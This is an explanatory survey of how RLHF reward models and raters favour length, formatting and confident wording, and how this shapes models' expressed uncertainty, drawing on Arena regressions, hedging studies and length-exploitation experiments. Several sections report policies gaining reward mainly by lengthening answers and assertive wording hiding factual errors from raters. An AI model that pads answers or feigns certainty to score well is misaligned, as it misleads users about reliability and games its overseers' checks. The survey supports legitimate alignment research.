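# Length, style and confidence bias in reward models, and its effect on expressed uncertainty

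## How fine-tuning on preferences works, and how expressed uncertainty is measured

A reward model is a neural network that gives a chatbot's answer a single score. Developers train it on preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the answer a human or AI rater preferred. They then fine-tune the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The score should track quality, but raters and reward models also respond to surface features. Length bias is a difference in reward due to length between answers of equal quality, and style bias is the equivalent for formatting, fluency and ease of reading. A reward model can also favour wording that sounds certain over wording that expresses doubt, which matters because people use such wording to decide how much to trust an answer.

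The overall procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is one of several stages that turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes it from instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which improves performance in domains such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Preference training deals with qualities that are hard to check or even specify, and Lambert describes it as largely a matter of style.

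### From a rater's choice to a reward

The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with these answers. They then sampled several answers from their models for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives up to 36 pairs per ranking. They trained a reward model to predict these rankings. In the last step, the language model being trained, called the policy, answered about 31,000 prompts without any human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and an optimiser adjusted the policy towards higher scores.

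The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the labels are noisy. They are also relative. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong, in which case the label marks the better of the two. Some projects let raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, for example on an eight-step scale, but training often reduces this rating to a plain win or loss. Many open datasets now use a strong language model as the rater.

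To build the reward model, developers usually take the instruction-tuned language model and replace its output layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with one that produces a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects that number to the raters' choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

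P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference, however large, into a probability between 0 and 1. Solving for the difference gives the log odds of the preference:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B. The odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and ln 1.5 is about 0.41, so A should score about 0.41 higher than B. An even split corresponds to a gap of 0, a 75% preference to 1.10, and a 90% preference to 2.20.

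Training finds these gaps by minimising −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. With 60 votes for A and 40 for B, the average loss is 0.693 when the two rewards are equal, falls to its minimum of 0.673 when A's reward is 0.41 higher, and rises again beyond that. Real datasets rarely have a hundred votes on one pair, so the reward model has to pool evidence from similar pairs, and this can lead it to reward surface features. The loss doesn't account for why raters chose an answer, so if they picked the one with a bulleted list in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, the loss would be lowest when a bulleted list adds 0.41 to the reward.

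A reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Adding the same constant to all of these rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can at best determine the rewards up to a constant for each prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0.

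### From the reward to the policy

An optimiser that pursued reward alone would soon push the policy into strange text that the reward model had never met and scored unreliably. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, normally the instruction-tuned model from which training started. The policy π should maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it is the average of ln(π / π_ref) over answers that the policy π produces, and it equals zero only when the two policies are identical. The coefficient β controls how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

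This objective has an exact solution. For a prompt x and an answer y,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Writing out the KL term and rearranging turns the objective into −β × KL(π ‖ π*) plus a quantity that does not depend on π. The best possible value of the first part is zero, and π reaches it only by equalling π*. The best policy is thus the reference policy with every answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

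If the reference policy in the earlier example produces A and B equally often, and A's reward is 0.41 higher, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives A 60% of the time, which matches the split among the raters. At β = 0.5 the share rises to 69%, and at β = 0.1 to 98%. With a small β, the chatbot can therefore almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred. Since the formula contains only the ratio r/β, multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by it. Lamparth and colleagues conclude from this that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. The reference policy matters too, because an answer it never gives keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward.

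Computing Z(x) is impossible in practice because it sums over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, instead approach the optimum in small steps. They sample answers from the current policy, score them, and make the tokens in the better answers more likely. Training may stop well short of the optimum, so the formula describes the direction in which training pushes a chatbot better than it describes the finished chatbot.

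Best-of-N is a simpler way to use a reward model. It draws N answers from a policy, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. Only the ranking of the scores affects which answer is kept. Suppose half of a policy's answers contain some feature, and the reward model scores every answer with the feature above every answer without it. The best of four answers lacks the feature only when all four do, about 6% of the time. For the best of sixteen, the chance is below 0.002%. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the policy on the winning answers. According to Lambert, successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

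In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to train on preferences without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, inverts the formula for the optimal policy. If the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β), then the reward must equal β × ln(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry compares two answers to the same prompt, so that term cancels, and the preference loss becomes a function of the policy's own probabilities. Training then raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. It uses a fixed set of pairs, without sampling new answers during training. The trained policy still defines a reward function, β × ln(π / π_ref), which researchers can test for biases as they would any other reward model. Lambert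 rates DPO slightly below reinforcement learning in quality but considers it much simpler.

### Token probabilities, stated confidence and hedges

Papers on the "confidence" of language models may mean any of three quantities, and the three can disagree.

Token probabilities, the numbers from which a model samples its next word, are an imperfect measure of its belief. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that these probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. A model may be sure of a claim but spread its probability over many phrasings, so that each one looks unlikely. Adding up the probabilities of all the paraphrases is feasible for a one-word answer but not for a paragraph. One workaround is to append the question of whether the answer is true and measure the probability of the token "True". This still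 requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial models do not reveal.

Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in its answer, as a number or in words, such as "61%" or "medium confidence". Researchers usually have to prompt for it. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, for instance, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) instruct the model to follow its answer with a score from 0 to 10. Stated confidence can differ from the probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on other arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, stated confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0 (in percentage terms, where lower is better), against 37.4 for token probability. On multiplication and division, where only one answer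 is right, stated confidence did worse, at 15.5 against 10.4. This fits their argument about wording, because token probabilities did worst where a model could be right in more than one way, although the question sets also differed in difficulty.

Hedges are phrases that express doubt, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". Strengtheners, such as "I'm certain that", express confidence, and a plain statement contains neither. Most users encounter a model's uncertainty through this kind of wording, which is also the hardest form to measure. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual ways of converting such phrases into numbers: collecting human ratings of each expression, learning a mapping from a small set of examples, or having another language model judge the phrase in context. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025),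 in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, released a large dataset of hedges with human confidence ratings and a small program that does the conversion. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a meta-analysis that places 35 common expressions on a scale from "impossible" to "definite". Any such scale records how people read a phrase on average, but not whether the model's use of the phrase matches its reliability, since the model may have learned the phrase as a habit of style.

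### Calibration error and AUROC

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes the common version, which sorts answers into equal-width bands of confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages these differences, weighting each band by its number of answers.

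Take ten invented answers, six of them correct:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.00 = 0.18. No band is underconfident, so this equals average confidence minus overall accuracy, or 78% minus 60%. Ten answers are far too few for a real estimate, since the ECE would have dropped to 0.12 if the one wrong answer at 95% had been right. The result also depends on how the bands are chosen, and Lin and colleagues use bands that each hold the same number of answers.

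A more serious weakness of ECE is that it doesn't measure whether confidence helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave 60% to all ten answers would score a perfect 0, though its confidence would be no help in telling them apart. Researchers therefore often also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table has six correct and four wrong answers, which make 24 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 11 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 5. The AUROC is therefore (11 + 4) / 24, or about 0.63. The model that gave 60% to every answer would get 0.5, the same as chance.

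AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the confidence values. If the 95%, 75% and 50% in the table are changed to 99%, 98% and 97%, the AUROC stays at 0.63, while the ECE more than doubles to 0.38. Training that raises a model's confidence across the board can therefore leave AUROC unchanged and make ECE much worse. The mean squared error that Lin and colleagues report is sensitive to both ordering and calibration. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that stating one's true probability gives the best expected score.

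### One question at three levels of confidence

Suppose someone asks what year the Suez Canal opened. The right answer is 1869, and a tempting wrong answer is 1859, the year digging began.

| Wording | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | I'm not sure, but I think the Suez Canal opened in 1869. | I'm not sure, but I think the Suez Canal opened in 1859. |
| Plain statement | The Suez Canal opened in 1869. | The Suez Canal opened in 1859. |
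| Strengthener | I'm certain that the Suez Canal opened in 1869. | I'm certain that the Suez Canal opened in 1859. |

Within a column the date stays the same, so any difference in reward must come from the wording, but not necessarily from the confidence it expresses. The hedge has twelve words, the strengthener nine and the plain statement six, so a reward model with a length bias would score them differently even if expressed confidence did not affect its scores.

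Whether any of the six sentences is calibrated depends on how often the model answers similar questions correctly. If it gets 95 in 100 right, the strengthener is reasonable even when the date is wrong, and if it gets 55 right, the hedge is reasonable even when the date is correct. A rater comparing two of these sentences can look up the date, but not the model's record on similar questions.

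## How raters and readers respond to length, polish and hedging

### Length and formatting in human votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models side by side and vote for the one they prefer. Its operators turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, here with one strength for each chatbot instead of one reward for each answer. A chatbot that writes long, heavily formatted answers may rank high because its answers are better or because voters like how they look. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group that then ran the site tried to separate the two by adding style to the regression:

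P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z).

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, z is the list of style differences between their answers, and γ is the list of weights for those differences. The first version had four style features: length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values, then normalised the result. Before normalising, a 20-token gap is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

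LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an update from April 2025 under the site's later name, repeated the regression with extra features for tone and emoji. The estimated weights were:

| Feature | 2024, length and formatting | 2024, length only | 2024, formatting only | 2025, with tone and emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.267 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | – | 0.111 | 0.020 |
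| Headers | 0.024 | – | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.019 | – | 0.056 | 0.014 |

If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other answer wins about 56% of otherwise even matches. Having one standard deviation more lists raises the win rate by less than one percentage point. Lists look more important when the regression omits length, because long answers also tend to contain more lists.

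These weights have little effect on any one vote but can reorder a close ranking. With all four features in the regression, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. In the 2025 update, tone mattered less than length. The tone weights ranged from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, and the weight for emoji was close to zero. In the raw votes, which are not adjusted for length or model strength, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Arena, as the site is now called, suggests that voters may find a neutral tone disengaged. It defines neutral as calm, factual and objective. Many careful answers also sound this way, but the classifier did not measure expressed confidence.

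Scale AI, a data-labelling company, runs a similar leaderboard in which people compare two answers during their own conversations. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Two models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned text without Markdown and ranked low, and adjusting for Markdown alone moved o3 from 9th to 5th. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may take the delay, which is not part of the answer, as a sign of more thorough work.

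These results don't establish a length bias in the strict sense, which would require comparing answers of equal quality. The regressions adjust for each chatbot's average strength but not for the quality of each answer. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. The length weight therefore combines the appeal of length itself with the value of the added content, and LMSYS proposed randomised trials to separate them. The weights also may not apply to other uses. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that style had different effects on votes about search-based answers, so from August 2025 the site stopped adjusting that ranking for style by default. In May 2026 it corrected for two other biases in battles that began inside ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if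 they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation.

### When a preference for length is reasonable

A longer answer often contains more of what the user wanted. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate this legitimate advantage from the rest of length's effect on ratings. They divide the quality a rater perceives into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency, lack of toxicity and other properties that do not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure as conditional entropy and which grows with length. They hypothesize that perceived quality rises with the sum of the two.

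They tested it on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each answer with a reference answer, mostly with GPT-4 as the rater. First they varied desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. Answers pasted three times, which triples their length but adds no information, won fewer than half of their comparisons with the originals. So did answers that GPT-4 wrote when told to fill them with broad, unrelated detail. GPT-4 as a rater therefore did not simply reward a higher word count. Next they asked for concise or detailed answers without otherwise constraining quality. The detailed answers beat the originals, which beat the concise ones.

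Hu and colleagues also had 25 people who work with language models rate the answers. Compared with GPT-4's ordinary answers, its concise answers won 10.8% of the time and its detailed answers 61.6%. Compared with answers in the same length range, the concise answers won 29.6% of the time and the detailed ones 56.0%. Much of the concise answers' disadvantage therefore came from being compared with longer answers.

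The benefit of length also has a limit. Hu and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write answers within set ranges of words, and had GPT-4 compare them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words:

| Average length in words | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 67.0% |

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that human raters gave longer answers higher scores until repetition became a problem.

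The division into desirability and information mass explains why padding fails, but not whether raters overvalue length. Entropy measures how much varied content a text holds, so a paragraph the user doesn't need can raise it as much as one they do. Since entropy rises almost automatically with length, finding that high-entropy answers win is close to finding that long answers win. Steyvers and colleagues ran a stricter test, described below, of whether people trust an answer more when it is longer but no more accurate.

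### Readability and polish

Few studies directly measure how readability or fluency affects ratings. Hosking and colleagues come closest, with two experiments. In the first, one group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, and another group scored the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and the rest were reference texts from the source datasets. A regression of the scores on the errors gave the largest weight to refusing a reasonable request. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt had much smaller weights. Grammar and spelling errors had no weight, but only about 1% of the texts contained any, so the experiment cannot show how much raters would mind them.

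The crowdworkers also had trouble judging one property at a time. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less likely to be true, yet the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them, perhaps because a bad overall impression affected how they judged each property.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave five models hidden instructions that changed the style of their answers. One pair of instructions varied complexity, asking for either simple language suitable for a child or an expert's technical vocabulary. Another pair varied assertiveness. The models produced 1,500 answers, including those given without a style instruction. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the quality of the answers, marked their errors, and rated how complex and assertive they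 sounded. The three researchers then checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

The crowdworkers gave slightly higher scores to complex answers, and perceived complexity had a correlation of 0.53 with quality. They may have been responding to confidence, since they also tended to rate simple answers as less assertive. Complexity had little effect on how often they reported factual errors. They reported errors in 5.1% of simple answers and 4.4% of complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%. Complex language did seem to hide repetition, which the crowdworkers noticed in 3.2% of the complex answers and the researchers in 15.2%.

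### Assertive wording and missed errors

Assertiveness had a much stronger effect on whether crowdworkers noticed factual errors:

| Style instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers reported fewer. Crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones, although they had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They also reported misrepresentations of the prompt in 8.5% of cautious answers and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers found them in 14.6% and 19.3%.

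The researchers' figures are rough. If they spread their 300 answers evenly over the five style conditions, each percentage rests on about 60 answers at most, and Hosking and colleagues concede that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased. The style instructions also changed the content of the answers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which may explain why they contained fewer errors. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The table excludes refusals, but including them did not significantly change the conclusions.

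Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), and the cautious answers received the lowest scores. This is weaker evidence of bias than the missed errors are because, as Hosking and colleagues point out, good answers may come across as more assertive. In one of their examples, a model told to sound uncertain replied that it knew little about making sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater could reasonably mark that reply down for failing to answer the question.

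### Hedges in preference data

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four public preference datasets for hedges and strengtheners to find out whether raters prefer confidently worded answers. The datasets cover web-assisted question answering, summaries, general instructions and conversations with an assistant.

| Wording | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers |
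|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedges and strengtheners (words that add certainty) were both more common in the rejected answers. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. They also chose plain answers 9% more often than strengthened ones, although Zhou and colleagues had expected raters to favour certainty.

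These are differences between answers that raters happened to see, and a hedged answer may also have been less accurate or less complete. The three comparisons suggest this. If wording alone explained why strengtheners lost to plain statements and hedges lost to strengtheners, hedges should have lost to plain statements by roughly the sum of the two gaps, but they lost by about the same 9%. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so some labels may not reflect human preferences.

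When β is small, training can magnify even a difference this slight. If "9% less often" means a split of 54.5% to 45.5%, and the reference policy hedges half the time, the optimal policy makes a plain statement in 55% of answers when β is 1, but in 86% when β is 0.1. The reward model can also increase the penalty. Zhou and colleagues tested one trained on these same datasets, and it scored hedges far below the other two kinds of wording.

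### What readers do with confident wording

Zhou and colleagues also tested how such wording affects people who have to act on an answer. They designed a game that asked for the capitals of little-known countries, which few participants knew. An AI agent named Marvin offered an answer, and the player chose whether to rely on it or look it up later. In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening words of Marvin's answer, such as "I think it's", for 106 questions each. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after either a strengthener or a plain statement, but only about 10% of the time after a hedge. Leaving out hedges therefore makes an answer sound certain to readers, even without a strengthener.

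In the other versions, participants saw the full answer and received feedback over 50 rounds. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Each version had 25 new participants, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring 20% to screen out careless participants.

When Marvin used strengtheners only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones, players soon learned the pattern and made the right decision 97% of the time. In the overconfident version, Marvin gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds and was perfectly calibrated for the remaining 30. Players made the right decision in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones. By then they also relied slightly more often on hedged answers, at 9% against 3% in the control setting, although every hedged answer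 in this version was wrong. Giving five right answers with hedges did no such lasting damage, as players in that version made the right decision in 66% of the early rounds and 98% of the later ones.

Zhou and colleagues describe the players in the overconfident version as overreliant, because in the first 20 rounds they relied on 81% of the strengthened answers when only 66% were correct. But players gained or lost one point each time they relied on an answer, so relying on it helped on average whenever it was more likely right than wrong. At 66% accuracy, a player who could not tell the right answers from the wrong ones would do best to rely on all of them, for an average gain of 0.32 points each. The later rounds are more convincing evidence of harm, because players did not make full use of wording that had become perfectly reliable. The "lasting" effect was measured only within 30 rounds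 of one game, with no follow-up session.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied trust in longer explanations. They asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence, measured from token probabilities, ranged from low to high, so that between 50% and 63% of the answers were correct. Participants could not see this confidence, and most lacked the expertise to answer the exam questions alone, so they had to judge largely from the text.

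People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' token probabilities were. In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of expressed confidence with three lengths. People trusted answers more when the explanations expressed more confidence. They also trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, even where longer explanations did not accompany more accurate answers. Hu and colleagues' experiments lack this stricter test, which suggests that people treat length as evidence of correctness when it is not. People's trust was better calibrated, and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, when the level of confidence expressed (low, medium or high) matched the model's internal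 confidence.

### Whether a hedge deserves its penalty

Raters who mark down hedges may have a good reason. A model that adds "I'm not sure, but" to every answer makes each one longer without helping anyone decide which to check. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between the assertiveness of models' explanations and the models' internal certainty. It scored assertiveness with a trained model whose scores agreed fairly well with human perception (a correlation of 0.55). When tone and certainty are this weakly related, raters lose little by ignoring tone and can reasonably penalize wordy hedging.

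Explicit hedges can carry more information than that. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to express their certainty on four-option exam questions, answers with strengtheners were correct 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%. Guessing would give 25%. The answers with strengtheners were badly overconfident, but a reader who checked the hedged answers first would have found more of the errors. The defence therefore holds only for some models and some kinds of wording.

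Pairwise labels also work against hedges even when raters are unbiased. Suppose a model is right on 55% of some class of questions. Each answer has two versions, a plain statement that readers take as full confidence and a hedged one that they read as 55% confidence. A careful rater looks up the truth and prefers the version whose confidence has the smaller squared error.

| | Plain statement | Hedge | Preferred version |
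|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right (55%) | 0 | 0.20 | Plain statement |
| Answer is wrong (45%) | 1 | 0.30 | Hedge |
| Average error | 0.45 | 0.25 | |

The plain statement wins 55% of the comparisons, although its average error is nearly twice that of the hedged one. It wins by smaller margins than it loses by, but the labels record only which answer won. The same happens whenever the model is right more than half the time. Some of the penalty on hedges in preference data could therefore come from raters who check their facts and have nothing against uncertainty. Training those raters to appreciate hedges would not remove that part of the penalty.

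### AI raters

The language models that label many preference datasets have biases of their own. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether hedges and strengtheners change an AI rater's verdict. One part contains 2,000 model answers to factual questions. The rater is given each answer with its question and a reference answer, and has to decide whether the model's answer is correct. GPT-4o inserted the hedges and strengtheners into existing answers, and human annotators checked that the results read naturally. The hedges are therefore unrelated to whether an answer is correct, and they should not affect the verdict of a rater that has the reference answer.

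The results for two AI raters on 1,000 answers by GPT-4, of which 844 were correct, were as follows:

| Share that the rater marked as correct | Hedge | Plain statement | Strengthener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, right answers | 47.8% | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, wrong answers | 12.8% | 53.2% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, right answers | 91.8% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, wrong answers | 23.8% | 32.1% | 26.3% |

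Adding a hedge made the smaller model mark about half of the correct answers wrong. The model also rejected more of the incorrect answers, but its accuracy on those improved because it was reacting to the hedge rather than the error. The larger model was far less sensitive to hedges. The study's five AI raters also included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Most of the five preferred plain statements to strengtheners and strengtheners to hedges, the same order that Zhou and colleagues found in preference data. Larger models were generally less affected. All five date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures for the 8B model probably overstate the problem for a current frontier model.

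The second part of EMBER asks the rater to pick the correct answer from a pair. In a related test, adding hedges to a stronger model's answers made AI raters switch to a weaker model's answer in more than 30% of cases. A developer who used such a rater to label training pairs would teach the reward model to prefer the worse answer in those cases.

Human judges in the same study based their verdicts on correctness and ignored the hedges. That seems to contradict Hosking and colleagues, whose crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The results probably differ because the answers in Hosking's study were harder to check. EMBER includes only pairs in which people could clearly tell the right answer from the wrong one. Hosking's crowdworkers had to find errors for themselves in summaries, product descriptions and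 how-to guides, and may have relied on tone where checking took effort.

AI raters' preferences can also be a poor guide to other goals of training. *Style Outweighs Substance* finds no correlation between these preferences and more concrete measures of alignment.

On length, people and AI raters are closer than on hedges. Researchers often describe a taste for long answers as a fault of AI raters, but the human ratings that Hu and colleagues collected show a preference at least as strong. The table gives win rates against GPT-4's ordinary answers:

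| Model that wrote the answers | Concise, human raters | Concise, GPT-4 as rater | Detailed, human raters | Detailed, GPT-4 as rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.8% | 16.0% | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.7% | 11.1% | 46.1% | 50.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 9.2% | 13.2% | 45.5% | 42.7% |

People were harsher than GPT-4 on concise answers from all three models. The gap between detailed and concise answers was about one percentage point wider for people than for GPT-4 in the first two rows, and seven points wider in the third. These averages can obscure disagreements about particular prompts. On a prompt about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while the human raters chose a much shorter one.

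## How reward models score length and formatting, and why the direction varies

Raters have a fairly mild preference for longer answers, but reward models trained on their choices have often learned a strong one. In some experiments from 2023, most of the reward a chatbot gained in training came from writing longer answers. In at least one test, several newer reward models err the other way, sometimes scoring a padded correct answer below a shorter wrong one.

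### How a slight skew becomes a shortcut

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack takes its labels from upvotes on technical forums. RLCD consists of conversations in which a language model wrote two answers, one when prompted to be helpful and the other when prompted to be unhelpful. The researchers then measured the correlation between reward and length within sets of eight answers to the same prompt.

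| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

WebGPT's labels had the mildest skew toward longer answers, but the reward model trained on them had the scores most closely tied to length. The labels were also the hardest to predict. The reward model got 61.5% of them right, only about six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer.

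A correlation of 0.72 means that much of the variation in reward goes with length. The reward for length can still be small if the reward model has learned little else. A reward model that had learned only that long answers beat short ones 55.7% of the time would score them just 0.23 apart. But Singhal and colleagues set the KL coefficient β to 0.04. At that value, even with this small gap, a policy that started with equal shares of long and short answers would produce more than 99% long ones at the optimum.

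Singhal and colleagues studied how the reward models came to depend on length by tracking the gap between the rewards for the chosen and rejected answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the reward model had trouble learning from them. When the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, both in pairs where it agreed with the raters and in pairs where it didn't. The researchers suggest that reward models rely too much on a small set of easy pairs in which length predicts the raters' choice. Length is probably easy to learn because it is the same feature in every pair, whereas learning to spot a factual error in one answer does little to help with the next.

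The skew in the labels is only part of the cause. When the researchers resampled RLCD so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

### How much of the reward gain was length

Training with PPO against these reward models raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band, where any gain must come from something other than length.

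| Dataset | Total reward gain | Gain at similar length | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT rests on little evidence, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. On Stack, answers were already close to the length limit before training, so the policy had less room to gain reward by making them longer.

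The researchers then dropped the learned reward model and rewarded length alone. The reward was 1 − |length / target − 1|, which peaks when an answer reaches a target length. They compared the results with the original model's answers, using language models that imitate human raters:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
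| Longest of eight answers from the original model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The learned reward model was thus hardly more useful than a target length. The simulated raters may favour long answers, but this can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer on average than the answers from length-only training but won less often. Length-only training must therefore have changed the content too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the win rates on those two datasets fell to 53% and 51%.

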